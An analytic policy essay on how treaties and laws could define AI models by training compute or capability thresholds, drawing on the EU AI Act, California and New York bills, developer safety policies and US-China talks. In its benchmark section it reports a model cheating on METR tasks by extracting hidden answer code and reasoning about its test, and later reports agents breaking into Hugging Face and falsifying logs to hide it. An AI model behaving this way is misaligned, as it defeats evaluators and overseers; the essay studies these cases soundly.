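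In the worked example, suppose one firm trains the model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a second firm generates the extra data and trains the model on it. The second firm is responsible only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the first. Its training takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is exactly a third, so it is not responsible. If it also has to count the 10²⁴ FLOP it spent generating the data, its total is 44 percent of the first firm's, and it is responsible.

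The guidelines leave it unclear which figure to use because they define "training compute" in two ways. For models without systemic risk, they count only the operations that directly adjust the parameters, but they use the broader cumulative total to decide whether a model has systemic risk. The original model here was below the systemic-risk threshold, which suggests using the narrower figure. On that reading, neither firm would have to notify the Commission of a model that took 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all, although the Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk on its own initiative.

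A chain of firms could add even more compute. If three firms in turn each add 30 percent to the total they receive, the final model has 2.2 times the original compute (1.3³ ≈ 2.2), or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in this example. The guidelines do not specify whether the "original model" is the first in the chain or the previous one. SALT II avoided this problem by comparing every new missile with those tested by a fixed date.

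Under SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced another covered model, according to the California State Assembly. A fixed number is easier to apply than a fraction of the original training compute, because the firm doing the fine-tuning does not need to know how much compute the original developer used.

SB 53 has no such number, and its wording allows two readings. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and another improves it with 10²⁵, for a total of 1.05 × 10²⁶. In California and New York, a "frontier developer" is someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The second company used only a tenth of the threshold, so it can say the law does not apply. But the law's total includes "the original training run", so a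 regulator could answer that the second company must count the first one's compute too. The engrossed Illinois bill, which predates the enacted version, leaves out the words about what the person has used, which would make the regulator's argument easier.

The states also let developers partly decide when a modified model needs a new public report. They require one for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and tell each large developer to describe in its own safety framework how it judges whether a modification is substantial. Two companies could therefore make the same change and only one would have to report it.

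### Why a fixed number becomes outdated

Better algorithms and data let developers get more ability from the same compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, then after three years a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do what would have taken 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. If it halves every six months, the figure is 6.4 × 10²⁶, and if it halves every two years, about 2.8 × 10²⁵. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of more than 20, so negotiators who want a threshold to last need to know the rate quite well.

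Scher and colleagues expect, without committing to a rate, that by the time a treaty took effect, models trained at their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be more capable than models trained with that much compute today, "potentially much more". They note that the well-known Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took only about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, though such research would be much harder to define and monitor than chips.

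Developers can also improve results by spending more compute when people use a model, for instance by letting it work on a problem for longer. None of the laws above counts this. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much training compute such methods could save:

| Method | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| Expanding a smaller trained model | 20 to 76 percent |
| Reusing a trained model, as in distillation | up to about 10 times |
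| Spending 100 to 1,000 times the optimal compute during use | about 100 times |
| Spending 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the optimal compute during use, for mathematics and coding | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They warn that these estimates come from experiments not designed to measure savings. The biggest savings would also make each answer extremely expensive, so they are more of a concern with a government or criminal group working on one hard problem than with a public chatbot.

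In the earlier *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler thought that improvements after pre-training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They suggested setting thresholds somewhat lower as a safety buffer. The later estimates for mathematics and coding are hard to reconcile with their view of post-training improvements, but the buffer is still sensible.

### Which way should a threshold move?

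Governments that agree a threshold is out of date may still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. If the purpose is to keep all models below a certain level of ability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. If the purpose is to regulate only the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as developers train bigger ones. Pistillo and Villalobos reported about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10²⁶.

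The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the first purpose. The AI Act and SB 53 lean toward the second. The Commission interprets the Act's "high-impact capabilities" as a level that moves with the most advanced models, and California intends SB 53's definition to cover models "at the frontier". If two governments signed a treaty without agreeing on its purpose, they could in good faith propose revisions in opposite directions.

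The texts also differ in how easy the threshold is to change. The Commission can adjust the EU threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York will publish reports with any recommended updates from 2028, and Illinois will do so from 2029. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a treaty proposed by Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

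An early version of SB 1047 would have accounted for better algorithms by covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations "in 2024", judged by common benchmarks. Parties to an AI agreement with this test would have to agree on benchmarks instead of operations. The legislature dropped the test from the final bill. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, he questioned whether compute and cost were the right basis for regulation.

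### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for keeping compute is that a rule can use it alongside other criteria. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it is unusually capable. Under the guidelines, the lower threshold is not decisive either, so a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP.

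Exceptions to a compute threshold work within the EU because one authority decides them. Rival governments would each be tempted to rule that their own models were harmless, much as the Soviet Union said that its radar was for tracking satellites. A treaty could reduce this risk by using compute only to decide which models a government must declare and open to joint testing. A counting mistake would then lead to an unnecessary test or a late declaration, which is easier to correct than a banned model that has already been trained.

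California law requires the Department of Technology, when it reviews the definition of a frontier model, to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. The same standard is useful for counting training compute. By that standard, a rule should rely on the number of chips and the hours they ran rather than on the origin of the training data or the reason for abandoning a run, because an outsider would have to take the developer's word for the last two.

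## Can an agreement define what an AI model is able to do?

A limit on training compute restricts what goes into a model, but governments worry more about what the finished model can do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. An agreement could limit those abilities directly. AI companies already try to define these abilities in their safety policies, but the definitions depend on words such as "significantly" and "novel". In 2026, testers also got very different scores from the same model by changing how they ran or marked the test.

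### Why limit capability?

Compute is only a rough sign of ability, and ability can change while compute stays the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol did much better at a set of puzzle games after a change in the test software. A compute limit would apply to the model in the same way before and after the change.

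A capability limit would apply directly to a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, based its first safety policy in 2023 on "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, for example in the biology useful for making weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards. Under such a rule, whether a model needs those safeguards depends on its dangerous skills, regardless of its size.

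The main drawback of defining a model by its abilities is that a developer discovers them only by testing it. If a treaty banned a capability, the banned model would already exist when anyone learned that it was illegal, and someone might already have copied it. Ability also has no natural unit. A missile has a definite throw-weight even if nobody has measured it, but a model's ability depends on the task, the software around the model and the number of attempts.

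### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's summary of the framework's two levels, a model at "High" could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while one at "Critical" could introduce "unprecedented new pathways" to it. Two governments could disagree about where "High" ends and "Critical" begins. Suppose a model finds software flaws a hundred times faster than human experts do. Finding flaws is an existing pathway, but at that speed an attacker could do things that were impossible before.

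In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its next model. It had rated earlier models High. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it then rated the new model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical. Being unable to rule out a capability is a lower bar than showing that a model has it, and a treaty would have to choose between them. A limit could apply only once tests demonstrate the capability, or it could apply unless the owner proves the capability is absent, as START I did for large new bombers. The second rule is safer, but it may be very hard to satisfy. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

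Anthropic's thresholds are longer and more specific. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 includes the terms below. The readings in the last column are hypothetical.

| Wording | What Anthropic adds | How two states could read it |
|---|---|---|
| "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons | an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background | a large relative increase in their chance of success, or a chance that is high in itself |
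| "novel" chemical or biological weapons | harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse | a new agent only, or also a known agent that someone has altered |
| "functionally substitute" for scarce experts | a "small number" of experts means, for example, hundreds | the model does all of the expert's work, or only the hardest step |
| fastest rate of "extended progress" in AI | at least three model generations | three major releases, or three numbered updates |
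| "substantially attributable" to automated research | as opposed to more staff or compute, for example | the main cause, or one of several necessary causes |

"Significantly" is the most open to interpretation of these terms. If a model raises a small group's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the chance is ten times higher, but the group will still almost certainly fail. Two governments could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether the model's help was significant.

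Anthropic's footnotes remove some doubt. For novel weapons, they describe the kind of team the model would be helping (one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes) and compare the model with what such a team could do using the best AI of 2023. This fixes the date of the comparison, as SALT II did for new missiles.

The company can also change its wording when it likes. Until May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms. To cross it now, a model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist. On a literal reading, a model that greatly helped an expert team but couldn't replace such a specialist could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic called the change a clarification,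 but if one party to a treaty made the same edit, its rival could treat it as an amendment.

### What counts as doubling the pace of AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the closest any of these definitions comes to a number. A model crosses it in either of two ways. It could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires two things:

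- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest extended rate it has seen without much help from AI.
- It is plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to automated research, so that a continuing trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

"Double" means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In Anthropic's example, compute and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Double the rate is then 81 times (9²), not 18. If AI doubles the pace of work on algorithms but has no effect on the supply of chips, algorithms improve 9 times and compute grows 3 times, for a combined gain of 27 times. That is a year and a half of normal progress (9^1.5 = 27), so the threshold is not met,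 although a government could truthfully say that AI had doubled the pace of research on algorithms.

Readers found an ambiguity of this kind soon after Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The text referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could mean progress in AI capabilities or in researchers' productivity. In April it specified capabilities. In July it revised the threshold again, because people had asked about a case in which the pace of progress stays level only because AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. If the pace would have fallen by half without AI, AI has doubled it, but an observer would see no change. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

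These were good-faith revisions by one company interpreting its own rule. A rival government would have a harder job, because it might notice faster progress but could not see the cause. The developer could say that it had hired more people or bought more chips, and the government could not check that claim without the developer's internal records.

### One model, several scores

A treaty could avoid some of these words by setting a limit on a test score. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and METR's result depended mostly on how it scored those attempts.

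ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a similar spread with a different cause. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two "harnesses", programs that connect a model to a test. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The other uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long records.

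| Model and test | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours (95 percent interval: 5 to 40) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | cheating counts as success | over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | standard harness, low reasoning effort | 17.5 percent, for $38,166 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | standard harness, maximum effort | 62.7 percent, for $26,098 |
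| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI's features, no reasoning | 96.7 percent, for $23,457 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI's features, high effort | 99.9 percent, for $18,817 |

Suppose a treaty banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal only under the rule that counts cheating as failure. Even under that rule, its legality would be uncertain, because 24 hours lies well inside the estimate's margin of error. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

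Counting cheating as failure makes less sense in a treaty about dangerous abilities than in a test of whether a model does what people ask, because breaking into a test's hidden files is itself a hacking skill. It would also reward cheating, since a model that cheated more would score lower and be more likely to stay under the treaty's limit.

ARC Prize decided to keep publishing both kinds of score. The standard harness gives a fair comparison between companies, and the other shows how a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. Many reports mixed the two up, comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 percent. TNW pointed out the mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admitted that it had made the same one.

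A treaty could require testing a model with one agreed harness (the software used to run it) or with the best software available. The choice resembles the one between the INF Treaty's two range rules, the farthest a missile had flown and the farthest it could fly. Both sides can check a score on an agreed harness, as they could check a missile's longest flight, but the model may be able to do more. Testing with the best available software gets closer to what a hostile user could achieve. The owner knows best how to get good results from its model, but would have a strong incentive not to try if the treaty limited the model's capabilities.

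### What a test would have to specify

To give two governments the same score, a treaty would have to fix at least these conditions:

- The tasks, and who knows them in advance. If both governments know them, developers can train for them, and if only one does, the other has little reason to trust the result.
- The tools, such as the harness, the ability to run code and access to the internet.
- The budget. A cap of $20,000 would have ruled out every standard run of Astra and allowed four of the six runs with OpenAI's features.
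- The scoring rule, including what counts as cheating.
- The success rate, and the number of attempts allowed. If a model succeeds once in five independent attempts, ten attempts give it an 89 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).
- The tester, and what access the tester gets.

METR did its evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR said that this had not changed any of its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's own scores to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. A Chinese inspector at an American company, or an American one in China, would want more independence than METR had but would probably get less.

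Models may also recognize a test and behave differently during it, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

Even a well-specified test can quickly stop being useful. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more moves than people to solve its games, but with OpenAI's features, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Once a model scores 99.9 percent, the test cannot distinguish it from a much more capable one.

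### When is it a new model?

SALT II and START I defined a new type of missile mostly by its measurements. An AI model's parameters are just as definite, since two copies are either identical or not. But a company can offer the same parameters with different safeguards. Anthropic screens requests to its models with separate programs called classifiers, and exempts some trusted users from them. A member of the public and a trusted laboratory can therefore ask the same model the same question and get different answers.

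Both services would break a treaty that limited what a *model* can do, because their safeguards would be irrelevant. The public service could be legal if the treaty instead limited what a *service* will do. This second reading gives developers a reason to build good safeguards, but the limit would only be as strong as those safeguards, and a thief who copied the parameters would not have to run the classifiers. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently with fewer built-in restrictions. The treaty would have to specify which version to test.

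Frequent updates also make it important to specify which earlier version a model is compared with. Suppose a treaty requires a new test when a model's score rises by 20 percent, and a developer improves the model by 8 percent a month. The model never needs a test if each version is compared with the previous month's, but it needs one after three months if it is compared with the last version tested (1.08³ ≈ 1.26). Anthropic once had a rule that used the last tested version. It called for a full assessment after a fourfold growth in "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it determines that a new public model is "significantly more capable" than those already covered.

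Agreements also need to define their deadlines. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that it had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month interval ended, and that its policy had defined the interval ambiguously.

A rule about new parameters would also miss the gain OpenAI got from two settings. The treaty could instead define the regulated object as a model together with its software. But customers build their own software around models, so there could soon be thousands of objects to test, most of them outside the developer's control.

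### Exceptions for defence, research and internal use

Cyber defenders look for the same flaws as attackers. OpenAI's framework describes cyber capabilities that both help protect vulnerable systems and create new risks of large-scale attacks. If a treaty exempted defensive models, a government could keep a powerful hacking model and call it defensive, much as the Soviet Union called its Siberian radar a space-tracking station. Without an exemption, both countries would have to give up tools that protect their hospitals and power grids, and neither is likely to accept that.

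Companies deal with this by choosing whom to trust. In 2024 Anthropic planned to adjust safeguards for partners according to "their overall trustworthiness and the beneficial nature of their use-case". A company can judge its customers this way, but two rival governments have no reason to accept each other's judgement about a military laboratory.

The threshold for automated research is mostly about models that work inside AI companies. An agreement that exempted research and internal use, on the grounds that the public would never touch the model, could therefore exclude the systems that the threshold was written for. Anthropic also thinks that the risk of an AI system sabotaging its successors is greatest, in the near term, within major AI companies. Its policy covers some internal models and gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis, starting when the company itself determines that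 one of them poses significantly greater risks.

A treaty could instead base an exception on visible conditions, such as a declared site, a limited number of users and complete logs. Anthropic aims to log all critical AI development work. Inspectors could check such logs, but they would then see research methods that the owner wants to protect. An exempt project could also help a developer carry out a forbidden one, as the INF Treaty's exception for fixed test launchers may have helped Russia develop the 9M729 missile.

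### What "super intelligence" covers

The United States and China have started to discuss AI without agreeing on what to call it. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the White House said they had agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The United States calls their new forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would meet by November. Beijing's statement refers to an AI dialogue, and The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) attributes the "Super Intelligence" name to the American side. Trump and six technology companies also used the term for a voluntary agreement on September 29, the White House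 Accord on Super Intelligence.

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people in nearly every field. The Trump administration uses it for AI in general. If the term ever entered a binding agreement, a government that wanted few obligations could say that the agreement covered only systems that don't exist yet, while the other side could apply it to every chatbot.

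The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that they had not specified which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely one was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

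They would have classified one recent incident differently. During a test in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, and tried to hide this by falsifying logs. That was clearly unauthorized access, but it may not have been serious harm in Chan's sense.

By November the talks had produced more commitments but no public definition. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen on November 19 without going into a definition.

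The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed on human control of military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase could cover the choice of a single target, while the second might cover only the start of an operation. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each decision or only watches.

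According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only Xi's call for the two countries to keep AI "under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. In the terms of the 1972 negotiations, the agreement looks more like a unilateral statement than a common understanding, because the published Chinese wording does not confirm the American details.

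### Ways to combine definitions

One proposal, which Heim and Koessler support, is to test the capabilities of models whose compute exceeds a threshold. This would keep the number of models to test manageable. But a model below the threshold might never be tested, however capable it became through better software. The two governments would also still need to agree on every condition of the test for models above the threshold.

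Another option is to forbid particular acts, such as letting an AI system launch a major military operation on its own. Applying such a rule doesn't require measuring what a model is able to do. But many of these acts can be detected only after they have caused damage, and an outside observer of a missile launch cannot tell whether a person approved it. A list of forbidden acts may also omit ones that its drafters didn't foresee. Canfil's experiment with an imaginary satellite treaty suggests that people usually read a narrow technical text as permitting anything unfamiliar.

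Anthropic would rather have developers argue that their models are safe than pass a fixed test. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must submit a safety argument and which arguments are good enough, and that countries harmonize their standards of evidence. This approach could work for new kinds of model, but Anthropic concedes that one actor's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". In the Standing Consultative Commission, the United States and the Soviet Union could discuss such differences for years without either having to give way.

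A technical body could also keep the definitions up to date, as the START I commission did for missiles, but it would have far more to do for AI. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and three of those revisions reworded capability thresholds. The START I commission could not change substantive rights or obligations on its own, and moving a capability threshold would change what each country may build. If both governments had to approve every change, either could block an update that hurt its own companies. They could let the experts decide alone, but each government would then be letting outsiders set limits on a technology it considers vital to its security.

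Some specialists doubt that the two countries are ready for anything so ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The Soviet Union accepted a definition of a heavy missile in 1975, after it had built the missile it wanted. A country that still hopes to catch up has less reason to accept a ceiling on what its models can do.
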